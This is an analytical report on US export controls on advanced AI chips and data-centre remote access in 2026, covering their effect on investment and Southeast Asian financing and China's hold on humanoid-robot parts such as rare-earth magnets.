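BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the other chip the rule names, has a TPP of about 20,900, which probably explains the 21,000 limit. Blackwell and Rubin exceed both limits.

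The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips or take foundry capacity from equally or more advanced chips for US users. For each product, the computing power it ships to China and Macau can be at most 50% of what it has shipped to customers in the United States since launch. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s for use in the United States, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. The cap therefore allows more exports of an older chip that sold well in the United States than of a new one.

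The Chinese customer must describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers. The exporter must list intended remote users that are in China, Russia and six other countries or have parent companies there, and confirm that none is a military or intelligence user. If the customer rents out the chips, the exporter must verify that the customer will not pass model weights trained on them to undisclosed users. Nvidia does not run the Chinese data centre, so it has to rely on its customer for much of this information.

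An independent American laboratory then has to confirm the chips' specifications by testing samples from every shipment. The testing must take place inside the United States, which exposed the H200s licensed in February to the 25% import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government taxes the chips when they enter the country. President Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, the day before the rule took effect, under Section 232, a law that allows import restrictions for national security. Chips for American data centres are exempt, so the tariff mainly affects chips that will be re-exported. A law firm's note on JD Supra discusses the rule and the tariff together because they are so closely connected.

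The opening has produced little trade so far. The best public evidence is the small February licence and Nvidia's few shipments by August. US law keeps individual licence applications confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many applications BIS refused or how many companies never applied. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year.

The new policy applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company requesting H200s for use in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip. This difference makes more sense if the aim is to keep sales inside a channel with American testing, named users and a tariff than if the aim is to keep computing power out of China.

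### The November 2026 rule on data centres

None of these rules stopped a Chinese company from renting access to chips. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian operator could buy accelerators lawfully and let a customer in Beijing use them over the internet.

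BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows that freedom. It took effect on November 19, 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS is still collecting comments. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the site will provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Those companies' foreign subsidiaries count too. BIS will review applications case by case.

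"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by failing to ask. A data centre operator that buys chips for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company needs a licence for the change of use. According to Morrison Foerster, putting American chips into a foreign-built system doesn't remove the licence requirement either, because the usual exemption for products with a small share of American content does not apply.

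Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS also makes claims about whether earlier rentals were lawful, though Morrison Foerster considers those claims open to challenge. An operator that relied on the 2009 advice could therefore have to defend its past rentals while applying for a licence to continue them.

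Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt because BIS does not consider them the same security threat. But the accelerators that run them can also train a language model, so an operator relying on the exemption has to know what its tenants are running.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transactions, which it must do monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one. The exemption covers only this destination requirement, so the data-centre requirement would still apply if Amazon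 rented more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies.

The rule also affects companies that design chips. Foundries and packagers already had to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre accelerator unless they could show otherwise. The November rule removes some ways to rebut that presumption for chips designed by companies in countries that face a licence requirement. A young chip company in Singapore may now struggle to get its design made at TSMC even if it has no Chinese owner or customer.

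BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document. It also threatened import restrictions and a lower standing in the US export system for countries that tolerate evasion, so an operator could lose access to chips because others in its country evade the rules.

### The threshold in chips and racks

Dividing 12 million by a chip's TPP shows how much equipment a data centre can rent to Chinese-owned companies before the requirement applies.

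| Chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million TPP | Equivalent equipment |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 5,068 | 634 servers of eight chips |
| H200 | 758 | 95 servers of eight chips |
| Blackwell, in the GB200 system | 301 | Just over four racks of 72 chips |
| Rubin | 86 | One rack of 72 chips and 14 more |

This is small for an AI data centre but still useful to a developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 has the same TPP as the H200, so the cluster had about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or about five months' work for 757 H200s. A cluster within the threshold can therefore handle modest training runs and a good deal of commercial use, but not competitive training of the largest models.

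Whether a single rack of Rubin chips needs a licence depends on which advertised speed counts. Nvidia gave 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second for training and 50,000 trillion for running finished models, where the chip can compress data as it works. A rack of 72 chips has 10.1 million TPP at the lower speed, which is below the threshold, and 14.4 million at the higher speed, which is above it. The technical note requires the highest theoretical value but excludes gains from sparsity, and it is not obvious whether this compression counts as sparsity.

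BIS set the threshold in TPP, so it will cover less equipment with each generation unless BIS raises it. The original figure of 4,800 became outdated in the same way. It corresponded to a leading data-centre chip in 2022, but within a year Nvidia's best gaming card had passed it.

### Three hard cases

A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore that wants to buy 500 H200s needs a licence because of both its parent and the destination, and it faces a presumption of denial. If it instead rents them from an American-owned data centre in Singapore, the supply can be lawful without a licence, because 500 H200s total only 7.9 million TPP. Even above 12 million TPP, the operator would get case-by-case review. A Chinese company can therefore rent foreign computing power more easily than own it, although it might train the same model either way.

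The result could change if the company moved its headquarters, because the test concerns where the ultimate parent is based. A firm that Chinese founders started in Beijing and then genuinely moved to Singapore might no longer meet the test. BIS still expects suppliers to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by people in the restricted countries. A new address on the company register would be weak evidence of a move if the managers and the controlling shareholder had stayed in Beijing.

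Suppose an operator rents 400 H200s to the same Chinese customer at each of two sites, one in Malaysia and one in Indonesia. Each site provides 6.3 million TPP, and together they provide 12.7 million. The rule adds the two totals if the sites are "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The operator almost certainly needs a licence if the customer can run one job across both sites, but probably doesn't if the sites share only an owner and an internet connection.

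Most large cloud services fall between these extremes, because they copy data between regions and move work away from busy ones. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese-parented customers from the rest. It is also unclear whether operators should count customers separately or together, because BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", but its summary refers to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H200s at one site, each is far below the threshold, but a cautious operator would count their total, which is 15.8 million TPP.

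The last case is a Chinese company's data centre in Texas. An export licence is necessary only when an item leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries, or changes hands or use within a foreign country. A domestic sale does none of these, so the May 2026 guidance applied the parent-company requirement only to destinations outside the United States. Under the 2009 advice, engineers in Beijing could then use the chips remotely without receiving an export. Under the chip rules, a Chinese company may therefore have more freedom in Texas than in Malaysia.

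It would face other obstacles. The government can review foreign investments on security grounds, and separate controls restrict dealings with blacklisted companies and military users. The data centre would also be easy for American inspectors to visit and subject to American courts, so it may worry US officials less than a similar site abroad. But the gap comes from the legal meaning of "export", so BIS can't fully close it by lowering a threshold.

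### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered changing that meaning. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of a chip as well as its physical movement, and so could cover the data centre in Texas. In the same month the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips much as it can with large arms sales. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made sellers offer chips to American customers first, was in the Senate's October 2025 version of the annual defence bill but not in the final law. BIS's January 2026 rule adopted part of the idea by making exporters certify that sales to China would not delay American orders.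 Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

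## The risk that rules change after the money is spent

A data-centre operator can plan around an existing licence requirement by choosing another site, another tenant or a weaker chip, and by budgeting for the extra cost. A future rule is harder to plan for because it may come after the operator has paid for the building and the chips.

### The cost of a rule and the cost of not knowing

Suppose a data centre costs 100 and will be worth 130 if today's rules last. There is a 0.3 chance that the government will adopt a rule that excludes the best tenants, which would reduce the data centre's value to 60. The operator can't recover the 100 once it is spent.

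| Situation | Expected profit | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows there will be no new rule | 30 | 130 − 100 |
| A new rule is possible, but the operator learns the decision before spending | 21 | 0.7 × 30 |
| A new rule is possible, and the operator builds without knowing | 9 | 0.7 × 130 + 0.3 × 60 − 100 |

The rule itself costs the operator 9 on average, because three times in ten the operator has to give up a project that would have earned 30. Not knowing about the rule before spending the money costs another 12 on average, because in those same cases the operator spends 100 on something worth 60.

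A government could save operators the 12 by announcing the same rule earlier. But early notice gives buyers time to stockpile chips, and US export law lets BIS act without notice. BIS released the November 2026 rule on a Sunday, and it took effect that Thursday.

### What a year's delay is worth

An operator that gets no notice of a rule change can still wait before investing. Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) explains when waiting makes sense. If a firm can't undo an investment and expects to learn more about its returns, it should invest only when delay would cost more than the new information is worth. The simpler textbook rule, to invest whenever the expected value exceeds the cost, leaves out the option to invest later.

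In the example, an operator that waits a year builds only if the rule has not come, so it has a 0.7 probability of earning 30, but a year later. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth 0.7 × 30 / 1.1, or about 19, today. Building now has an expected profit of 9, which passes the textbook test but is about 10 less than the value of waiting.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), compare such a project to a financial option, which gives its owner the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a set price. Building uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the cost of building. With that value included, building the data centre today costs 119, which is more than its expected value of 109.

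Bernanke also showed that the possible bad outcomes, rather than the good ones, make waiting worthwhile. If the new rule would leave the data centre worth 40 instead of 60, the expected profit from building now falls from 9 to 3. Waiting is still worth 19, because an operator that waits would not build in the bad case. If the good outcome rises from 130 to 150, the expected profit from building now rises by 14 and the value of waiting rises by almost 13, so the gap hardly changes.

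If delay costs only a year's interest, a small risk of a new rule makes waiting the better choice. With these values, the threshold is a little over 6%.

The government could still adopt the rule after the operator has waited a year and built. If *r* is the chance of that happening, the value of waiting is (21 − 40*r*) / 1.1. When the total risk is 0.30, waiting beats building now as long as *r* is below about 0.28. So only about a tenth of the risk needs to be resolved during the year for waiting to be worth the interest.

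### Why operators build anyway

The example also shows why most operators do not wait. If delay reduces the good outcome from 130 to *X*, waiting is worth 0.7 × (*X* − 100) / 1.1. This equals 9, the value of building immediately, when *X* is about 114. An operator that expects to lose more than 16 by arriving a year late does better to build before it knows the rule.

That is a loss of about 12%, which is plausible in this industry. The best tenants may have signed long contracts elsewhere, and other companies may have taken the power connections and the memory. The one benefit of waiting a year is that the operator can buy a newer generation of accelerators.

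Competition can make operators build too early. Suppose two operators want the same tenants, and the good outcome is worth only 110 to one that waits while the other builds. Each can expect 19 if both wait, but an operator that waits alone can expect only 6.4, less than the 9 from building. Each may therefore build simply because it fears that the other will, although both would do better by waiting.

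Splitting the spending is often better. Suppose the operator pays 20 now for land and a power connection, and pays the other 80 a year later only if there is no new rule. If the operator keeps its place in the queue, the good outcome stays at 130, and the plan is worth 0.7 × 50 / 1.1 − 20, or about 12. That is less than waiting would be worth if delay had no other cost, but more than building everything at once. Data centres suit this approach because the chips are most of the cost and go in last. The shortage makes it harder, because buyers have to reserve chips and memory long before they install them.

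An operator can also pay to limit its losses if the rules change. A contract clause or a flexible design that raises the value of the bad outcome from 60 to 85 adds 7.5 to the value of building now. Anthropic's right to leave its SpaceX contract at short notice is valuable for this reason.

### Nvidia's H20 chips

Nvidia had large stocks of the H20 when the licence requirement took effect in April 2025. It had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended that month, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

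The rule would have cost Nvidia these sales even with a year's warning. Most of the $4.5 billion write-down, however, was due to the lack of warning, because with enough notice Nvidia would not have made the chips or promised to buy the parts. It had first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but it could reuse some of the materials. In the next quarter it also sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. Nvidia could therefore recover part of its investment, even though the chip was meant for a single market.

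Despite the write-down, Nvidia may have been right to produce the H20 before the rules were certain. It had been selling the chip since 2024, and it sold more H20s in the weeks before the requirement than it later wrote off. If it had waited, it would have missed those sales and left Chinese customers to Huawei.

A planner who waited for the rules to settle would also have struggled to know when they had. In July 2025, three months after imposing a licence requirement on the H20, the US government told Nvidia that it would grant licences. In August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia sold very few. A planner who studied only American rules would have misjudged the Chinese market for the H20 even after the US government reopened it.

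### Southeast Asia after the November 2026 rule

The operators most exposed to the November rule had borrowed money to build data centres in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies. They had some warning. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, described reports early that month that Nvidia wanted its cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China.

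Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, has come under scrutiny over the possible diversion of chips to China.

TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* adds that Huang had lobbied President Trump to keep export controls loose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department and others had pressed for action on Megaspeed and chip exports for months, and the Commerce Department had stood in the way. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, concluded that the White House had forced Commerce to publish the rule. An operator that had judged the risk by Commerce's reluctance and Huang's access to the president would have lost both protections in about a week.

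Huang returned on November 23, less than two weeks after resigning, but the rule stayed in force. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate him and said information from the US government had convinced it that he posed no security risk. Nvidia's shares rose about 30% when the market opened, according to Combs (2026) in *Jensen Huang 'honoured to return' to Nvidia*.

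The Financial Times reported on November 26 that Nvidia had told server makers to stop shipping its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Supermicro then told buyers there that their orders would not arrive. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* cites an industry source who said the halt was temporary. If the halt included American-owned buyers, it went further than the rule, which exempts them from the new country requirement. A seller that faces penalties for a mistake has good reason to stop all shipments while its lawyers read the rule, but this leaves the operator with a building and no servers to put in it.

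*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) describes reports that some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell the Nvidia hardware they already have. These operators should find buyers because accelerators are scarce, but the rule that reduces the value of their investment also makes the hardware harder to sell. It covers transfers within the five listed countries, so even a sale to a local company without an American parent can require a licence.

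**Frozen loans.** The banks that arrange a large data-centre loan usually syndicate it, meaning they sell shares of it to other lenders. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) and CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) describe six loans in trouble.

| Borrower or project | Loan | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Banks postponed their checks |
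| Zankore, Indonesia | Up to $3.1 billion | Syndication stalled |
| PaleBlueDot, for a site in South Korea | About $600 million | Lenders asked whether it needs a licence |
| Aolani, Singapore | $480 million | Banks asked more questions |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank withdrew |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

These loans total almost $11.5 billion. They are delayed but not in default. In late November, Faisal (2026) noted in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* that nobody had reported a cancelled deal.

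Zankore comes closest to the worked example. Nokia, Nvidia and an Indonesian telecoms company are developing it together. It signed its loan in September 2026, two months before the rule, and has not drawn any of the money. Its lenders, including Citigroup and ING, now want to know whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia, and what would happen if the United States delayed, refused or withdrew a licence. Until Zankore draws the loan, the banks lose little by waiting for an answer. Two people told Reuters, whose report AsiaOne carried, that lenders might prefer to cancel a signed but undrawn loan if the borrower failed to get a licence.

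Waiting is much more expensive for an operator that has already started building. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that an operator could lose a major customer and still owe money for reserved power, construction and interest. Refinancing can also stall. Yicai Global describes a company that has a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients. When the company asked to extend its loans, the lenders delayed the process. A project can therefore run short of cash before any official refuses it a licence.

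The clearest loss of business so far is only partly due to the rule. DayOne, a large data-centre landlord, is ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed unit that had rented 18 megawatts in Malaysia, enough for about 9,000 accelerators at two kilowatts each. Coglianese (2026), in *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, links the decision to the new curbs. But *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) reports that the United States had also put the tenant on a trade blacklist, which would have given any landlord a reason to end the contracts. DayOne has also paused its plan to list its shares in the United States.

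Nobody knows how much other business is at risk, because most tenants' identities are not public. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of the working capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants. The share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. In Malaysia and Thailand, the known share is already above 45%. Only 16% of capacity in Southeast Asia is in data centres that companies built for their own use, compared with 48% in the United States. Landlords own the rest of the region's capacity, and they suffer directly when a tenant leaves.

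The bad outcome may be milder than these figures suggest. Bankers told Reuters that they were being more careful but not abandoning the region. Borrowers in Asia and the Pacific raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and December 2, 2026, 45% more than in 2025, although nearly all of that period came before the rule. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert quoted by Yicai Global, expects operators to look for customers outside China or to install Chinese chips. A single operator could probably replace its tenants, but if many try at the same time, rents will fall for all of them.

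Operators that delay their projects now should soon learn how generous case-by-case review is, because existing operators need the first licence decisions by February 17. But the rules could still change after that. The Bureau of Industry and Security is taking comments on the rule until January 18 and could revise it afterwards, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list of five. Lawmakers also want to put further export controls in the annual defence bill, as Wen (2026) noted in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* the day before the rule took effect.

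### The Affiliates Rule

Companies have known the full text of the Affiliates Rule for more than a year but not whether it will apply. The rule concerns the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that cannot receive American technology without a licence. Before the rule, a listed company's subsidiary was usually free to buy that technology unless BIS had listed the subsidiary separately.

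BIS issued the rule in September 2025. It automatically extends the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least 50%. If one listed company owns 30% of a Malaysian operator and another owns 25%, the operator falls under the rule. The rule also counts indirect ownership, so if a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of a data centre, the data centre is covered. A supplier therefore has to find out who owns a customer, directly or indirectly, as well as check the customer's name against the list.

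The rule applied for about six weeks before BIS suspended it from November 10, 2025, after the October meeting between Trump and Xi. The suspension notice in the Federal Register included instructions for restoring the rule a year later, so it would return unless BIS acted again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), filed on November 5, just before the deadline, moved the date to January 10, 2027. Garcia Herrero gives the same day for the end of the US-China trade truce, so the rule's future probably depends more on the trade talks than on what its targets do.

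The one-year suspension gave companies that ship finished servers time to complete their sales, but it was much less useful to a company planning a data centre with a ten-year lease, because the rule could return before the servers were installed. A planner who delayed a project until November 2026 to learn the decision still faced two more months of uncertainty.

BIS estimated that the year's suspension would save companies 245 licence applications. That figure leaves out the sales that companies would not have attempted under the rule, and the work of tracing owners for customers who turned out to be unaffected. Much of that tracing is still worth doing before January, because it costs little compared with a data centre and the November rule requires suppliers to look at ownership even if the Affiliates Rule never returns.

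### When the government acts against the developer

A developer's own product can face the same kind of risk. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Department of War, the Pentagon's name since 2025, designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Congress created that label for the danger that an adversary could use a supplier's product to sabotage or spy on government systems.

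In the dispute, the government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) recounts Anthropic's court challenge to the designation. In August a federal district court largely agreed with Anthropic that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to hear the case again.

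Anthropic had more influence over this risk than a landlord in Malaysia has over the November rule, since it could have accepted the government's terms. But it couldn't easily wait for the courts, which had still not settled the matter eight months after the designation. If Anthropic had stopped reserving computing power until a final ruling, it could have fallen most of an Nvidia hardware generation behind its rivals.

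Anthropic kept making commitments instead. A designation can reduce its sales but not what it owes for computing. The company warned investors in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. Customers could delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts. Some of these customers may have no connection with the Pentagon, so winning the case would not necessarily bring them back.

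## Robot and sensor parts, and dependence on Chinese suppliers

The United States can cut Chinese developers off from advanced chips, but in robotics China has more to withhold. American and European robot makers buy many of their parts from China, and some of those parts have almost no suppliers elsewhere.

A buyer depends on a supplier if replacing it would take a long time or cost a lot. Market share is a poor guide to this because it only shows where buyers shop now. China makes about three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion battery cells and about nine-tenths of its rare-earth magnets, but robot makers depend on it more for the magnets. A humanoid robot carries only about 2 kilowatt-hours of cells, roughly a thirtieth of what an electric car needs, and several Korean and Japanese companies already make suitable cells in large volumes. No other country makes rare-earth magnets on anything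 like China's scale.

Suppose a company builds 1,000 robots a month, earns $10,000 on each and keeps two months of every part in stock. If its Chinese battery supplier stops delivering and a Korean supplier needs three months to start deliveries, the company loses one month of output, or $10 million. If its magnet supplier stops and a replacement takes 24 months, it loses 22 months of output, or $220 million, even though the magnets may cost less than the battery.

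Two published estimates of China's overall share do not separate the parts a buyer could replace in three months from those that would take years. China Internet Watch's *China Holds 63% of Global Humanoid Robot Supply Chain* takes its headline figure from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. 3DTested's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife-edge of US-China trade relations* quotes a partner at the consultancy Bain who estimates that 50% to 70% of the manufacturing and component expertise is in China.

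### The parts of a humanoid robot

McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* breaks down the cost of a humanoid's parts and rates how likely each part is to become a bottleneck. Actuators, the units that move the joints, account for most of that cost. A rotary actuator combines a motor with a reducer. A linear actuator replaces the reducer with a screw that turns the motor's rotation into a push or pull.

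| Part | Share of parts cost | Examples of suppliers | Bottleneck risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators, including the next three rows | 40–60% | Mostly the robot makers' own designs | Varies by component |
| Harmonic reducers | In actuators | Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco (Japan); Leaderdrive (China) | High |
| Planetary roller screws | In actuators | SKF (Sweden) | High |
| Rare-earth magnets | In actuators | Ningbo Yunsheng (China) | High |
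| Force and touch sensors | In the 10–20% for sensing | ATI (US); OnRobot (Denmark) | High |
| Cameras and lidar | In the 10–20% for sensing | Sony (Japan); Hesai (China) | Low |
| Onboard computer | 10–15% | Nvidia, Tesla (US) | High |
| Battery | 5–10% | CATL (China); LG Energy Solution, Samsung SDI (South Korea); Panasonic (Japan) | Low |

The frame accounts for another 5% to 10%, and wiring, cooling and other items make up the rest. The computer has a high rating because general-purpose boards, though easy to buy, take work to fit into a safe robot.

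Several of the riskiest parts come mainly from outside China. A few Japanese companies lead in harmonic reducers, and force sensors from Denmark or the United States are hard to replace because each one needs careful calibration. Chinese robot makers also depend on foreign suppliers. Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025) points out that American companies dominate processor chips, and that a few European and Japanese companies make most of the grinding machines that cut precise screws and reducers. If those machines became unavailable, Chinese factories would struggle to expand.

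Robot makers can also change a design so that it no longer needs a particular part. Some use ball screws instead of roller screws, which cost more but last longer, and some fit cheaper planetary reducers in the legs. Lidar is the easiest part to remove because a robot can rely on cameras alone, although lidar measures long distances better and works better in sunlight.

A simple robot hand with six independent movements can do 60% to 70% of what a human hand does, according to Bank of America Institute. A maker that wants more has to add small motors and touch sensors. Many of the best touch sensors come from start-ups, and there is no standard design, so changing supplier can mean redesigning the finger and retraining the software that reads the sensor.

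Some American companies make their own parts. Humanoid.guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence* reports that Figure AI builds its own actuators, hands and batteries. Tesla has looked for other suppliers for its Optimus humanoid. Zafar (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Humanoid Robot Mass Production Nears As Taiwanese Suppliers Gear Up*, cites a Taiwanese report that companies there will supply reducers and complete joint modules. Motors made in Taiwan or in Figure's own factory still need magnets.

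### What a robot costs without Chinese parts

In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for an Optimus robot would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and about $131,000 without them. Similarly, the bank found that Chinese vendors sell many key components for about a third of the Western price, according to Humanoid.guide's *Morgan Stanley Sees 5 trillion USD Humanoid Market by 2050*.

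At those prices, avoiding China adds $85,000 to each robot. A company building 300 prototypes could probably absorb the extra $25 million, but at a million robots a year the same gap would come to $85 billion. The real gap at that volume should be smaller, because Western parts are expensive partly because their makers produce so few. However, the estimate is too optimistic in assuming that suppliers outside China could deliver enough parts, and those parts may still contain Chinese materials.

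Newer estimates mostly give one cost instead of comparing two supply chains, and they cover very different machines. Bank of America's analysts expected a typical humanoid to need about $35,000 of parts by the end of 2025. They assumed 30 actuators, simple six-movement hands, one depth camera, one lidar and Chinese components wherever possible. *Physical AI, part 2* (Bank of America Institute, 2026) gives a cost of $90,000 to $100,000 for pilot-stage robots and forecasts that Chinese-built ones will fall below $17,000 by 2030. McKinsey's range is $30,000 to $150,000.

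The market research firm Counterpoint Research estimates that Tesla's latest Optimus cost more than $60,000 to make in the second half of 2026. This is higher than Morgan Stanley's figure with Chinese parts, even though Tesla still uses suppliers that are expanding in China. One reason is the new hands, which have 22 independent movements and account for nearly a fifth of the parts cost. McKinsey counts 50 actuators in the hands of an Optimus and 28 in the rest of its body.

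The Chinese company Unitree spends far less per robot than Tesla. CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026) gives an average price of about $25,000 and a gross margin of roughly 60%, which implies a cost of about $10,000 per robot. Unitree's best-known model is the size of a child, so some of the difference comes from the robot's size and not the supply chain.

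Morgan Stanley does not expect the gap to close soon. Its report *Humanoids* forecasts that in 2050 a humanoid will cost $50,000 in high-income countries, or $15,000 where buyers can use the Chinese supply chain. A forecast that far ahead is little more than a guess, but Tesla's target of a $20,000 production cost is much nearer. In 2025, analysts told Sun, a reporter at the South China Morning Post, that Tesla might not reach it without Chinese suppliers. At Morgan Stanley's prices for non-Chinese parts, a robot would cost more than twice the target even with two-thirds of its parts removed.

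### Why magnets are the hardest part to replace

A motor with permanent magnets is strong for its size because it doesn't have to use electricity to create all of its magnetic field. The strongest permanent magnets combine neodymium, a rare earth, with iron and boron. A humanoid robot needs up to 4.5 kilograms of rare earth magnets, according to *Every humanoid robot needs up to 4.5 kilos of rare earth magnets* (Mark, 2026).

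Rare earths are not especially rare. Dow (2026) explains in *Tesla's new rare-earth-free EV motor is a big deal* that neodymium is about two-thirds as abundant as copper. The difficulty is turning ore into a magnet, which takes several industries working in sequence.

China mines about 69% of the world's rare earths, according to McKinsey. Mining is the easiest step in the supply chain to repeat elsewhere, and the United States has a large mine at Mountain Pass in California.

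The ore contains a mixture of rare earths that behave almost identically in chemical reactions. To separate them, a plant dissolves the ore and passes it through hundreds of tanks, each of which changes the mixture slightly, until one element is nearly pure. China has about 90% of the world's capacity for processing and refining rare earths. A mine without a separation plant has to sell to a company that has one, and until April 2025 the Mountain Pass mine sent much of its output to China.

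To make a magnet, another plant turns the separated rare-earth oxide into metal, melts it with iron and boron, and grinds the alloy into a fine powder. It presses the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, bakes it solid, then cuts and coats the magnet. McKenna (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla will have ‘thousands’ of Optimus robots*, cites an estimate that China makes 92% of rare-earth magnets.

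A basic neodymium magnet can begin to lose its strength permanently at around 80°C, and a motor under heavy load inside a closed joint can get hotter than that. Magnet makers replace some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium to make the magnet harder to demagnetise. These "heavy" rare earths are much scarcer than neodymium in most ores, including the ore at Mountain Pass. Most of the world's supply comes from clay deposits in southern China and Myanmar, and China separates nearly all of it. Even if a new American mine provides plenty of neodymium, a robot maker may still be unable to get heat-resistant magnets for lack of dysprosium or terbium.

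### China's export licences

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Neodymium was not on the list, so a neodymium magnet containing none of the seven did not need a licence. Exporters still had to prove to customs officers what was in each shipment, and China's exports of all rare-earth magnets in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. They recovered over the following months.

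Tesla was one of the first well-known companies to report a problem with the magnet controls. In Rev's transcript of the April 2025 call, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*, chief executive Elon Musk told investors that the controls had affected Optimus. He said Tesla could build motors without permanent magnets, but its engineers had designed the arm motors around them because a robot's arm has so little space. China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go to military uses, and Tesla was hoping for a licence.

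Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Humanoid Robot Plan Hampered by China Rare Earth Curbs* (2025) forecast weeks of delay for exporters, while a Shanghai export lawyer whom McKenna cites expected shipments to the United States to take at least six months. Musk still predicted thousands of robots by the end of 2025, but 3DTested reported that Tesla had made several hundred prototypes by February 2026.

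The magnets may explain only a small part of this shortfall. On the same call, Musk said that almost nothing in Optimus except its computer had an existing supply chain, and that any of about 10,000 unique items could delay production. Tesla was also still redesigning the robot, so it would have struggled to build thousands of them even with enough magnets.

A week after Musk's call, Bank of America Institute wrote that the supply of neodymium magnets would not become a bottleneck in the near term. This was reasonable in terms of volume, since even 10,000 robots need at most 45 tonnes of magnets and the world makes more than 200,000 tonnes a year. But a robot maker can't use those magnets if officials won't let them leave China. By 2026 McKinsey had listed magnets among the parts with a high risk of bottlenecks, citing export licences as one reason.

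China announced much wider controls in October 2025. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) lists five more rare earths, along with processing equipment, battery technology and graphite materials. The controls also applied to some products made abroad that contain Chinese rare earths or were produced with Chinese technology, much as the US foreign direct product rule applies to chips from Taiwan.

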